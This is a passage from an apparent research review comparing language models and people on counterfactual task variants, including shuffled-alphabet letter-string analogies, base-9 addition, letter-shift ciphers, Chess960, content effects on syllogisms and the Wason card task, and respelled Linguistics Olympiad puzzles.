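The peer-reviewed version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds evidence for the other side. When they asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time for intervals between −2 and 2. Random guesses among the whole numbers in that range would do better. But giving a distance as a number differs from reading off the next letter, and only a solver that converts letters into positions has to calculate distances. The two tests also used different versions of GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell's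 reordered alphabets left at least six letters in place.

The number of displaced letters offers another way to tell the explanations apart. A solver that counts along the printed alphabet has the same job whether two letters have moved or twenty. A solver that ignores the printed alphabet and recites the ordinary one will still be right wherever two neighboring places hold their usual letters. If $n$ letters have moved, the chance of this for a random pair of neighbors is

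$$\frac{(26-n)(25-n)}{26 \times 25},$$

which is 85% for 2 letters, 65% for 5, 37% for 10 and 5% for 20. So counting predicts a single drop as soon as the order changes, while reliance on the ordinary alphabet predicts a steady decline.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline in Llama-3.1 70B, whose accuracy on puzzles adapted from Lewis and Mitchell's fell as the alphabet departed further from the usual order. This suggests that the model relies on the ordinary alphabet, but it doesn't rule out counting. A model that uses the usual order where possible and counts only when that order doesn't apply would show the same decline.

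The results on symbol puzzles don't fit the counting explanation well. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest symbol puzzles used alphabets of only ten symbols, which should be easier to count along than 26 letters, yet the GPT models did worst on them. The choice of puzzles may be part of the reason, since the symbol set contained only successor and predecessor problems. Both require the solver to produce a new symbol, and Hodel and West had found that GPT-3 did best on problems whose answers needed nothing new.

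### GPT-4 with code, and what its parity with people shows

To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues gave the same puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It typically used a program to look up each letter's position, without being told to. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (P = 0.496 in the preprint, 0.92 in the journal version). GPT-4 without this ability did far worse than people, with 21.7% correct.

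The version with code wrote long answers in varying formats, so the researchers scored them by hand and used only 120 puzzles, ten for each kind of change at each step size. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the error counts in the preprint.

| Change | Ordinary step, correct out of 10 | Longer step, correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
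| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

GPT-4 with code was nearly perfect on some types of puzzle and failed every "fix the sequence" problem, so an overall score close to people's can hide large differences between types. Lewis and Mitchell observe that it matched or beat people where number patterns help and did less well on fixing and sorting, where such patterns don't help. However, 16 of its 20 wrong answers on fixing a sequence followed a valid alternative rule. Across all types, 46% of its errors followed such a rule, close to the 39% for people.

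GPT-4 ran a program to measure the step in only one of the extend-the-sequence problems with the longer step, and that was the only one it got right. In the other nine, it assumed a step of one place. Webb and colleagues take this as further proof that counting is what limits GPT-4. But GPT-4 could have counted by running a program in those nine too. It may have assumed a step of one because that is usual in such puzzles, so the errors could also come from reliance on a familiar pattern.

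The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people and GPT-4 with code are equally good. People gave 1,176 answers and GPT-4 gave 120. Even if all of these were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points either way, and the test would miss a real difference of 13 points about one time in five. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code fell from 40 correct answers to 30 when the step grew, and even this 17-point drop was not significant (P = 0.066). A P value doesn't measure similarity, so the change from 0.496 to 0.92 doesn't strengthen the case for parity. To show parity, the researchers would have had to state in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then test enough puzzles to rule out a larger one.

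Hand scoring is less of a worry. The scorers knew that the answers came from GPT-4, but checking whether a string of letters matches the expected one leaves little room for judgment, and they published every response. They also regenerated GPT-4's response whenever it did not commit to an answer. This is not obviously unfair, since people had to give an answer too, but each new attempt gave GPT-4 another chance to find a rule on the problems it had the most trouble with.

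In the preprint, plain GPT-4 had to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code could also reason in writing first. The journal version separates the effects of code and written reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning without code improved GPT-4's accuracy (P = 0.004) but left it well below both people and GPT-4 with code. When Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 with code not to run any, it scored 22.5%, almost the same as plain GPT-4, so the difference between the two came from running code. They also ruled out the worry that GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's published puzzles, since it did about as well with a second, newly shuffled alphabet.

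### Whether code is a fair aid

The argument for allowing code is that people can already find a letter's position reliably, by looking back at the printed alphabet as often as they need and running a finger along it. GPT-4 has no equally reliable way to do this without code. If the test is meant to measure analogy, failing to find positions shouldn't count against the model.

But GPT-4 used code for more than counting. Once it has replaced the letters with their positions, bfzt and bfzn become 6 7 8 9 and 6 7 8 10, and pdic becomes 21 22 23 24. The puzzle is now about ordinary numbers, which are at least as familiar as the ordinary alphabet. In Webb and colleagues' worked example, GPT-4 also wrote a program to apply the rule and produce the final string. Converting the letters to numbers and back resembles converting a base-9 sum to base 10 and back. The critics had never denied that models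 do well on familiar versions, so GPT-4's success after turning the variant into a familiar version doesn't refute them.

Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection. They point out that people also solve new problems by recasting them as ones they know, and that analogy itself consists of mapping something unfamiliar onto something familiar. GPT-4 chose the conversion and wrote the program without help, so the system as a whole did solve problems it hadn't seen. This is a good answer to the charge that GPT-4 only mimics its training text, but it is weaker support for the counting explanation. The conversion removes both the counting and the unfamiliar order, so the experiment can't show which of the two was the obstacle.

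Lewis and Mitchell also object that Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to exclude arithmetic on letters, such as working out that t comes eleven places after i, because the aim was to study general ways of seeing a likeness. This objection concerns the purpose of the puzzles and doesn't show that a model without code faces the same task as a person.

Researchers could separate counting from familiarity with a simpler experiment that prints each letter's position beside it (1 x, 2 y, 3 l and so on) and doesn't allow code. If GPT-4 then matched people, counting would have been the main obstacle. They could also test GPT-4 with code on the ordinary alphabet and give the same people both alphabets. In their reply, Webb and colleagues tested only shuffled alphabets, so their results compare people with GPT-4 on those alphabets but don't measure how much either's performance differs from that on the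 ordinary one.

### Later models, other alphabets and children

These puzzles can be hard for models even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes tests of two small open models on successor and predecessor problems in that alphabet. After two solved examples, both models got most of the successor problems right but struggled with predecessors. On predecessor problems, one of the models, Gemma, produced the changed letter correctly only 23.6% of the time, although it copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time. Both kinds of problem use the familiar order and require a move of one place. The difference probably arises because the alphabet appears in text mostly from a to z, which may also explain GPT-4's trouble with reverse alphabetical order.

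Except in *In-Context Learning Amplifies*, which tested two small models, the letter-string results above come from models that answered immediately or wrote a fairly short chain of thought. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, such as o1. Those models nearly closed the gap on McCoy and colleagues' acronyms and ciphers, so the gaps on rearranged alphabets may also have shrunk, and current systems may no longer have them.

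The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) also proposes an explanation that falls between counting and memorization. It attributes the models' drop in performance to trouble retrieving relevant knowledge, abstracting from it and representing the problem in a new way. The last of these fits the experiment with code rather well, since the program supplied a new representation.

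Children are a useful comparison because they have practised the alphabet far less than adults. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave letter-string analogies to children, adults and language models, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, and then in a domain further removed from both. The order of the Greek alphabet appears in a great deal of text, so a language model has probably been exposed to it far more often than a child has. If familiarity with the order were all that mattered, the models should have had the advantage on the Greek puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell, discussing an earlier version of the study, report that the models did poorly compared with people on the altered puzzles.

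## People on unfamiliar number bases, letter shifts and chess positions

In the letter-string studies, people solved the same kind of altered puzzles as the models. No published study appears to have done this for the three best-known counterfactual tasks, which are Wu and colleagues' sums and chess openings and McCoy and colleagues' coded messages. The human evidence comes from teacher training and from psychology experiments on related tasks. We can't work out from this evidence how many of the models' items people would get right, but it does show how much people's performance depends on practice with the default version.

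### Adding in another base

Many courses for future schoolteachers include arithmetic in bases other than 10. *Prospective Teachers’ Explorations of Addition and Subtraction with Whole Numbers* explains that trainees know base 10 so well that they may never look closely at how it works. Educators therefore set whole-number tasks in bases such as 5, 8 and 20 to remove that familiarity. In *Preservice Teachers’ Acceptance of Number Concepts Instruction in Base 8*, a study by Harshman and Eisenreich (2016), trainees found the lessons useful and said that learning in base 8 reminded them of their own frustrations and struggles in elementary school.

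This teaching method makes most sense if base 8 is about as hard for an adult beginner as base 10 is for a child, and the trainees struggle only because they have lost the benefit of their practice. Their frustration doesn't confirm this assumption, since they would also be frustrated if base 8 were harder in itself.

Studies of these courses mostly examine how trainees think. In *Investigating prospective mathematics teachers’ use of concrete materials in place value concept*, Yılmaz and Tekerek had 24 future mathematics teachers add and subtract in bases 10, 6 and 3. The trainees worked in groups, used at least two kinds of physical counting material, and had four weeks to hand in written answers. *Preservice Teachers’ Reflections on Learning Number Bases and Teaching Base Ten* draws on interviews with 12 trainees, and *Solution Strategies of a Teacher Candidate* (2016) follows one trainee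 working in base 8.

None of these designs produces a human accuracy figure to compare with GPT-4's in base 9. Four weeks of group work with counting materials is far more help than the one short prompt GPT-4 got. An interview can show that a trainee converts to base 10 and back, but a dozen interviews are too few to show how common this is among adults or how many errors it causes.

Psychologists have studied single-digit addition in base 10 much more closely. The traditional view is that adults remember most of these sums rather than working them out each time. One piece of evidence is that, in repeated experiments, practicing sums such as 4 + 3 didn't make people faster at sums such as 3 + 2. But practicing some sums with zero did make them faster at other sums with zero, presumably because one rule covers them all.

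Adults take about 20 milliseconds longer to add for each unit increase in the size of the numbers. If they usually remember the answer and count only 5% of the time, each counted step would have to take about 400 milliseconds to produce this average (20 / 0.05 = 400). Some psychologists argue instead that skilled adults still count, but automatically and very fast. On both accounts, adults add quickly because they have practiced decimal sums for years.

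That practice could interfere with addition in base 9. Someone who adds 8 + 7 will probably think of 15 first and then have to correct it to 16. A person who had only used base 9 would not need to make that correction. Researchers testing people should therefore record the wrong answers as well as the score. An answer of 15 suggests interference from base 10, while 17 looks more like a calculation error. Wu and colleagues' filtered sums would suit such a test well.

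### Counting along the alphabet

The closest human task to a shift cipher is alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. This one is, because C comes two letters after A. Adding 2 to every letter of a message would encode it in rot-2. Adults know the alphabet but haven't memorized answers to such problems, so researchers can track the effect of practice almost from the beginning.

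Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, trained people on 40 of these facts, made from ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5. In the first of 12 sessions, response time rose by 486 milliseconds for each extra step, as one would expect if people were counting through the letters. Practice reduced the slope to 45 milliseconds. The participants needed about 115 milliseconds per letter just to recite the alphabet, so a slope this low suggests that they had stopped counting and begun to remember the answers. (The +5 problems account for much of the flattening. From +2 to +4, response time still rose by about 120 milliseconds per step, which is slow enough for counting.)

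Logan and Klapp tested a theory that Logan had proposed three years earlier in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988). On this theory, people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem, and after enough practice they retrieve the answer instead of calculating it. The skill should therefore not transfer to new problems. Logan and Klapp trained people on letters from one part of the alphabet, either A to J or K to T, and then switched them to the other part. Little of the improvement carried over.

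Adding 3 takes three steps in either part of the alphabet, so extra steps can't explain the poor transfer to unpractised letters. A difference between the two sets of letters can't explain it either, because some people trained on the first ten letters and others on the second ten. After twelve sessions, people were much slower on the letters they hadn't practised. People can therefore show a default-counterfactual gap, at least in speed, when the variant is no harder.

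Later experiments cast some doubt on whether everyone switches from counting to memory. The theory predicts a sudden speed-up on the largest additions, but only 6 of 19 participants in one experiment and 7 of 21 in another showed it. At the end of training, the others still took longer when there were more steps to count, so they may only have learned to count faster. Averaging the slopes across participants can hide this difference.

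An experiment at the University of Saskatchewan also recorded errors. Its 48 participants said the answers aloud and practiced each problem only six times, so most were probably still counting. The last column of the table shows the error rates expected if every step carried the same 2.4% risk of error as a one-step problem.

| Steps | Response time | Errors | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,195 ms | 2.4% | 2.4% |
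| 2 | 1,745 ms | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2,438 ms | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 2,805 ms | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 3,073 ms | 12.3% | 11.4% |

The number of steps in a letter shift predicts people's time and errors fairly well, and a shift of two falls between shifts of one and three. GPT-4 decoded most rot-1 and rot-3 messages but hardly any in rot-2. The human results give no sign that a shift of two is especially hard, which supports McCoy and colleagues' view that GPT-4 failed on rot-2 because it is rare.

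People might still score low on whole messages. At 93.7% accuracy per letter, a person who never checked the result would get a 42-letter rot-2 message completely right only about 6% of the time. For rot-13, with a 2.4% risk of error per step, the chance would be practically zero. People working this way would do poorly on both ciphers but better on rot-2, whereas GPT-4 did far better on rot-13. This extrapolation is rough, because the participants counted forward by at most five letters, while decoding rot-2 means counting backward. People decoding a real message would also have paper and could use the surrounding words to correct mistakes.

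Half of the participants in Saskatchewan had a first language other than English. They took longer than the native English speakers to recite the English alphabet (8.4 seconds compared with 5.1) and made more errors on the first ten problems (18.3% compared with 8.3%). Over the next fifty problems, both groups had an error rate of 6.9%. A human baseline with only ten items per person would have shown a large effect of familiarity with the alphabet, which disappeared after a few minutes of practice.

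### What chess players remember

Researchers have also tested people on familiar and unfamiliar chess positions for decades, mostly on how well they remember them. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the board. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

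Chase and Simon concluded that strong players see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remember each group as a unit. The master didn't need to know the particular game. In a further test with nine new positions, the master recognized four but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%). A large store of common patterns can thus help a player recall positions they have never seen, and could likewise help a language model answer a question it hasn't memorized.

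The study had only three players, too few to rule out a modest advantage for stronger players on random boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled random positions better than the weakest. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board and about five more in a position from a game. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, a study of 36 players, better players kept an advantage even when the researchers randomized both the location and the distribution of the pieces.

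This advantage also appears outside chess. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* summarizes a meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which found that skill correlated with memory for random material at 0.42 in games and 0.36 in programming. Practice with the default therefore helps a little even with random material, so a person's score on a counterfactual variant doesn't measure performance without practice.

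Random boards are a poor match for real positions, though, because they lack regularities that would help anyone, such as pawns standing in rows. Mirror images avoid this problem. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, showed 25 players four kinds of position: unchanged, with White's and Black's sides exchanged, with left and right exchanged, and with both changes at once. In all four, the same pieces attack and defend each other. The outcome under perfect play is also the same after allowing for color, except in the few positions where a player could still castle.

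Exchanging left and right made a reliable difference, but exchanging the two colors' sides did not, perhaps because most patterns occur on both sides in ordinary games. The table gives the percentage of pieces that players placed correctly.

| Players | Left and right unchanged | Left and right exchanged | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 |
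| Strong club players | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 |

Each group lost about a fifth of its score. Masters lost the most in percentage points, but the proportional losses don't support the conclusion that stronger players depend more on familiar patterns.

Gobet and Simon also gave the task to a computer program that had learned only by storing groups of pieces and their exact locations from several thousand grandmaster positions. When left and right were swapped, recall fell by an average of 11.4 points for the program and 10.3 for the players. The program did no reasoning about chess, so storing patterns is enough to produce a gap about as large as the human one, even when the task requires the same work.

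### From memory to play

Familiarity matters for choosing a move as well as for recall. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested expert players who specialized in different openings. On problems from their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. They also considered fewer lines and looked further ahead in familiar problems than in unfamiliar ones.

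Comparing specialists in different chess openings helps to separate familiarity from difficulty. If one opening leads to harder problems, they should be harder for everyone, including that opening's specialists. So if each group does better in its own opening, the advantage must come from practice. The change of method also means that the number of steps in a person's solution can depend on familiarity, as Wu and colleagues suspected for melodies.

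Familiarity can also directly impair performance. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, chess players were given problems that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations lower in skill. Experts on a board with swapped knights and bishops might likewise see a standard opening move before noticing that it isn't available.

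### Chess960 and the swapped board

In 1996, the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed Chess960, a counterfactual variant of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 arrangements. Top players of ordinary chess often follow known variations for the first 15 to 20 moves, and Fischer wanted to remove the advantage of memorizing them. Wu and colleagues altered the board for a similar reason.

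It isn't obvious that the other 959 arrangements are as difficult as the usual one. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, measured this with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. At each turn, he compared the program's evaluations of the best move and the second-best. The smaller the difference $\Delta$ between them, the harder it is to identify the best move. The measure in bits is

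$$S = \log_2\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}\right),$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the smallest difference that a player can reliably notice, which Barthelemy set at a tenth of a pawn. If the two moves are equally good, $S$ is 1 bit. If one is clearly better, $S$ is close to zero. He then added up the values over ten moves by each side.

The usual arrangement scored 11.2 bits, above the average of 9.7 and higher than about 72% of the 960 arrangements. The highest-scoring arrangement, at 17.2 bits, differs from the usual one only in that the knights and bishops are swapped. Wu and colleagues chose this same arrangement for their test.

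In the chess test, GPT-4 was asked whether openings were legal, which doesn't depend on how close the best two moves are. If it had been asked to find the best move, that closeness would have been a serious problem for the assumption of equal difficulty. Barthelemy found no significant dependence on the starting arrangement in the number of available moves or reachable positions, so the swapped board is ordinary in these respects.

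The score of 17.2 bits comes from a fairly shallow search, and Barthelemy warns that a deeper one could change the ranking. A high score also doesn't mean that people would play badly. If every turn contributed equally to the score, the best two moves on the swapped board would differ by only about two hundredths of a pawn, so choosing the second-best would barely hurt the player.

Barthelemy also looked at 1,000 ordinary online games and found that players generally thought longer when his measure of complexity was higher. Opening positions were an exception. Many are complex, but people play them quickly, which he attributes to memorization. So the measure predicts human effort reasonably well except where people have practiced the default most.

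These data don't show how well people play Chess960. Wins and losses wouldn't either, because both players lose their opening knowledge and one can still win. A better test would use a chess program to measure how much each move weakens the player's position, then compare the same players' first ten moves in Chess960 and ordinary chess. The results on specialists suggest that players would do worse in Chess960, but not how much worse.

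### Judging what is legal

Wu and colleagues' question about legality requires much less chess skill than any of this. A beginner who knows how the pieces move can judge whether a bishop's path is clear, while even a grandmaster can fail to find the best move. Evidence that people play less well from unfamiliar positions therefore doesn't imply that they would misjudge which moves are legal.

*Playing chess unconsciously* provides the nearest evidence on judging rules. Players had to decide whether a position showed a check (an attack on the king). Just before each position, the researchers flashed another one too briefly for the players to see consciously. Experts responded faster when the hidden position had the same answer, so they had evidently processed it without noticing. Novices did not show this effect, and in a second experiment with simpler but uncommon positions, experts did not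 show it either.

Simpler positions should be easier to process, so extra difficulty can't explain why the effect disappeared. The researchers conclude that long practice gives experts visual memories of particular arrangements. But the experiment measured small differences in speed, and experts can certainly recognize a check in an unusual position that they see clearly. They only lost the ability to do it automatically. Something similar may be true of the swapped board, where people would probably judge legality more slowly but could still do it accurately if they had time. Wu and colleagues predicted this, and these results fit the prediction but don't test it.

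### What a human drop can show

People have practiced the default throughout their lives, so a fall in their accuracy on a variant can't be a measure of its intrinsic difficulty. Suppose that a variant costs any solver $d$ points because of the extra work, and that lack of practice costs people another $h$ points and a model another $m$. The human gap is then $d + h$ and the model's gap is $d + m$. Subtracting one from the other gives

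$$(d + m) - (d + h) = m - h.$$

Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap removes the effect of difficulty, but also part of the effect of practice. The difference shows only how much more the model depends on practice than people do. If both gaps are 20 points, the difference of zero could mean that the variant is harder for everyone or that people and the model both rely on memory. The second explanation fits the mirror-image experiment well, because the performance of the program that only stored patterns fell about as much as the players' did.

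We can learn more about difficulty from human scores when they don't drop on the variant. As long as practice helps people more with the default than with the variant, $h$ is positive, and the human gap is at least as large as $d$. So if people do equally well on both versions, the variant can't be much harder for them. Hodel and West's students, for example, solved altered letter strings about as well as ordinary ones. This reasoning fails if the scores are close to zero or 100%.

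The formula also assumes that $d$ is the same for people and models, but they may use different procedures. Its assumption that the two effects add up is also uncertain, because in the mirror-image experiment players at different levels lost similar proportions of their scores but different numbers of points.

To measure $d$ in people, researchers would have to balance how much practice people have had with each version of a task. Adults can't unlearn base 10, but for some of Wu and colleagues' other tasks, some people are used to the default and others to the variant. Programmers who mainly use Python count list positions from 0, and those who mainly use R count from 1. If both groups predicted the output of programs in both styles, counting from 0 would be the default for the Python group and the variant for the R group. The Python group's gap would be $d + h$ and the R group's gap would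 be $h - d$, provided that both had practiced their own language equally. Half the difference between the two gaps would be $d$, the extra difficulty of counting from 1.

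## People on reasoning problems with altered content or spelling

Researchers can also try to keep difficulty constant by changing a problem's content or spelling but not its reasoning steps. Two groups have done this and tested both people and models. One gave logic problems believable, unbelievable or meaningless content, and the other respelled puzzles about unfamiliar languages.

### The same logic with different content

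People reason more accurately about familiar or believable situations than about strange or abstract ones. Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show it too. They wrote new problems for three well-known tasks, so that models couldn't reproduce published examples, and gave them to both models and people.

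In the easiest task, a simple entailment, the solver completes "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are" with either "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". The correct ending is "bigger than seas", although it is false of real puddles. In the believable version, seas are bigger than puddles, and the nonsense version uses the made-up words "vuffs" and "feps".

The second task is to judge whether a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, is valid. For example, all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be sapphires. Lampinen and colleagues wrote four arguments about each group of things, one for each combination of a valid or invalid argument with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. Judging by believability therefore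 gives the right answer for only half of the arguments.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the third task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. Each card represents a child, with an activity on one side and whether the homework is done on the other. The visible sides read "playing video games", "eating dinner", "homework is done" and "homework is not done". The solver should turn over "playing video games" and "homework is not done", because only those two children could be breaking the rule. In one version with an arbitrary rule, a card with a type of plant must also have the name of a philosopher, and the cards show a cactus, a horse, Socrates and Napoleon. The answer is the cactus and Napoleon. A common mistake is to choose the cactus and Socrates because they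 match the words of the rule, but the Socrates card can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

Lampinen and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United Kingdom. They later recruited another 360 and offered them a bonus for solving the card task. Each person got only one problem of each kind, so nobody could improve with practice. People and models both did well on the entailments, and content made no significant difference to accuracy there, but it made a large difference on the syllogisms. The regressions in the study's preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), imply these accuracies for three of the five models, with 48 questions in each column.

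| Model | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

People were also significantly more accurate when belief agreed with logic. Their fitted accuracy, derived from the residuals of a regression on 638 answers, ranged from about 21% to about 93% depending on the argument and its content. Like most of the models, people were especially prone to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable.

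Guessing between "valid" and "invalid" gives the right answer half the time, so if content that conflicts with belief only made a syllogism more laborious, accuracy should fall no lower than about 50%. PaLM 2-M scored 27%, and people did even worse on the hardest items, so both must have been answering from belief at least some of the time. The number of logical steps can't explain the drop either, because the form of the argument is the same whatever the content. A drop that people and models share is therefore not enough to show that a variant is intrinsically harder.

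Similar content effects in people and models don't show that the two fail independently for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could acquire a content effect. It could copy faulty inferences from the people who wrote its training text. Or it could learn, as people do, that most statements are believable, so believability helps predict what comes next. If the first explanation is right, people's errors are partly the source of the models' errors, and the human results can't serve as a separate check on the models' results.

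### What this means for the logic task with false premises

When Wu and colleagues made the premises of their logic problems false, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 16 points, but they didn't test people. The syllogism results make it likely that people would also lose accuracy on some of these problems, so the drop doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to models. We can't estimate from those results how many points people would lose, because the problems and the conditions differ.

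They also show that false content doesn't always make a problem harder. An unbelievable conclusion lowers accuracy when the argument is valid and raises it when the argument is invalid. For PaLM 2-M, the two effects cancel out. Its best-fitting regression depends only on whether belief agrees with logic, so it predicts about 56% accuracy whether the conclusions are believable or not. Comparing only these two groups would show no gap, even though belief determined many of the answers. In a task like Wu and colleagues', the size of the gap therefore depends partly on how many of the correct answers contradict common belief.

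### Arbitrary rules and the card task

The card task produced the lowest human scores. Solvers had to choose exactly two of four cards, so a random choice is right one time in six. The preprint's regressions give these accuracies for a typical rule, though accuracy varied a lot between rules, especially for the models.

| Solver | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who took up to 80 seconds | 8% | 12% |
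| People who took longer | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 73% |
| PaLM 2-L | 13% | 88% |

Both the slower people and the models did much better with realistic rules, but the models gained far more. The difference was not significant among the faster people. We can infer little about difficulty from this, because their accuracy was below chance with both kinds of rule and had almost no room to drop.

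An arbitrary rule might also be harder for a reason unrelated to logic. The solver has to know, for example, that Napoleon wasn't a philosopher before reasoning about the rule. Lampinen and colleagues checked for this by asking Chinchilla which of two cards better fitted each half of a rule, such as whether "surgeon" or "janitor" fits "work as a doctor". Chinchilla did no worse on the arbitrary rules, and if anything slightly better. They did not run this check on people.

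They also made absurd rules out of realistic ones. One required skydivers to have a wetsuit, though one of the cards still showed a parachute. Models scored close to chance on rules like this, but well above chance when a rule paired unrelated things, such as doctors and parachutes. People generally did poorly on both. Models, at least, seem to have more trouble with a rule that contradicts expectation than with one that merely makes no sense.

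### Content effects in newer models

Lampinen and colleagues' main results come from models from 2022 and 2023. In the journal version, they added several newer Gemini models from Google and found similar effects. They also found that a written chain of thought could help: when the prompt demonstrated the required reasoning, a strong model reached fairly high accuracy even on arbitrary and nonsense rules. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that models often reproduce human biases on syllogisms but sometimes overcome them.

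The effect was still present in late 2025. Most of the models tested in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) did better on syllogisms whose logic matched intuition, and adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites further work that found content effects across various rules of propositional logic (the logic of "if", "and" and "or"). These results don't show how large the effect is in the newest models.

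One way to remove the effect of belief is to take the content out of the problem. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses a language model to translate each sentence into a logical formula, then passes the formulas to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows. Whether the conclusion is believable doesn't affect the prover's answer. But a high score from such a system shows only that the model can translate the sentences, because the prover does the reasoning.

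### Respelled language puzzles

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, changed the spelling of problems but not their content. They started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the grammar and translate something new. The problems are written for students who don't know the language, but a model may already know it well. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for example, so it could answer a Welsh problem without working out the grammar from the examples.

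To prevent this, Khouja and colleagues swapped the letters of each language around. They had to choose the swaps carefully, because random ones can destroy the pattern that a solver needs to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to: -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı.

The vowels in each pair are pronounced with the tongue and lips in similar positions, which helps the solver see why they go together. The rewriting may therefore swap whole pairs but not split them. The Turkish word *evsiz* ("homeless") combines *ev* ("house") with *-siz*. If e becomes o and i becomes u, the word becomes *ovsuz*, and the ending still has the partner of the vowel before it. If e became o but i became ü, the word would be *ovsüz*, and the solver would have to learn an arbitrary pairing. A full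 rewriting can shuffle consonants too, under similar restrictions. The researchers also left unchanged people's names and any borrowed words that might help a solver get started.

They made up to six respelled versions of each problem. Their March 2026 revision covers models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. The best scores were about 59% on the original problems and 48%, by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. When they counted only each model's worst result across the versions of a question, GPT-5's score fell to 29%. This figure overstates the effect of spelling, because a solver that makes occasional random mistakes would also score lower if only its worst of several attempts counted.

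The drop varied widely across languages. Averaged over all models, scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 57 on the Italian one. On the harder problems, the drop grew with the number of people who speak the language, which Khouja and colleagues used as a rough measure of how much text in that language the models were trained on. If respelling only made the puzzles harder, there would be little reason to expect a larger drop in Italian than in a language with a few thousand speakers. This pattern is therefore better evidence of prior knowledge than the average drop is.

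A test that removed the information needed to solve the problems gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it translated an English sentence about a doctor into correct Welsh. Models may benefit from the original spelling without having memorized the puzzles. On five problems from 2025 that the organizers hadn't yet published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25% with the original spelling and 15% after respelling.

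Unusual spelling could also make problems harder by breaking up the chunks in which models read text. Khouja and colleagues tested this by making Aya 23, a multilingual model, read the foreign words one letter at a time. Its score on respelled problems didn't improve (3.5%, against 5.0% with the usual chunks), so they conclude that chunking alone can't explain the gap. This is weak evidence because both scores are so low, and the letter-by-letter input also produced more answers that they couldn't process.

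### The human trial

The respelled problems take the same steps to solve as the originals, but people might still find them harder. Khouja and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial with 172 people, giving 86 the original spelling and 86 the altered one. All spoke only English and had at least an undergraduate degree. Each got one of six problems meant for children aged 10 to 14 and had to spend 30 to 45 minutes on it. The researchers changed some of the words in both versions so that a quick search wouldn't find the solutions.

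| Language | People, original | People, respelled | Change for people | Change for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9% | 44.6% | +4.8 | −19.0 |
| Umbrian | 18.7% | 11.5% | −7.1 | −11.3 |
| Kabyle | 27.7% | 12.0% | −15.7 | −4.4 |
| Tariana | 7.1% | 0.0% | −7.1 | −10.0 |
| Ligurian | 22.9% | 24.8% | +1.9 | −27.8 |
| Amele | 15.0% | 3.3% | −11.7 | −4.5 |
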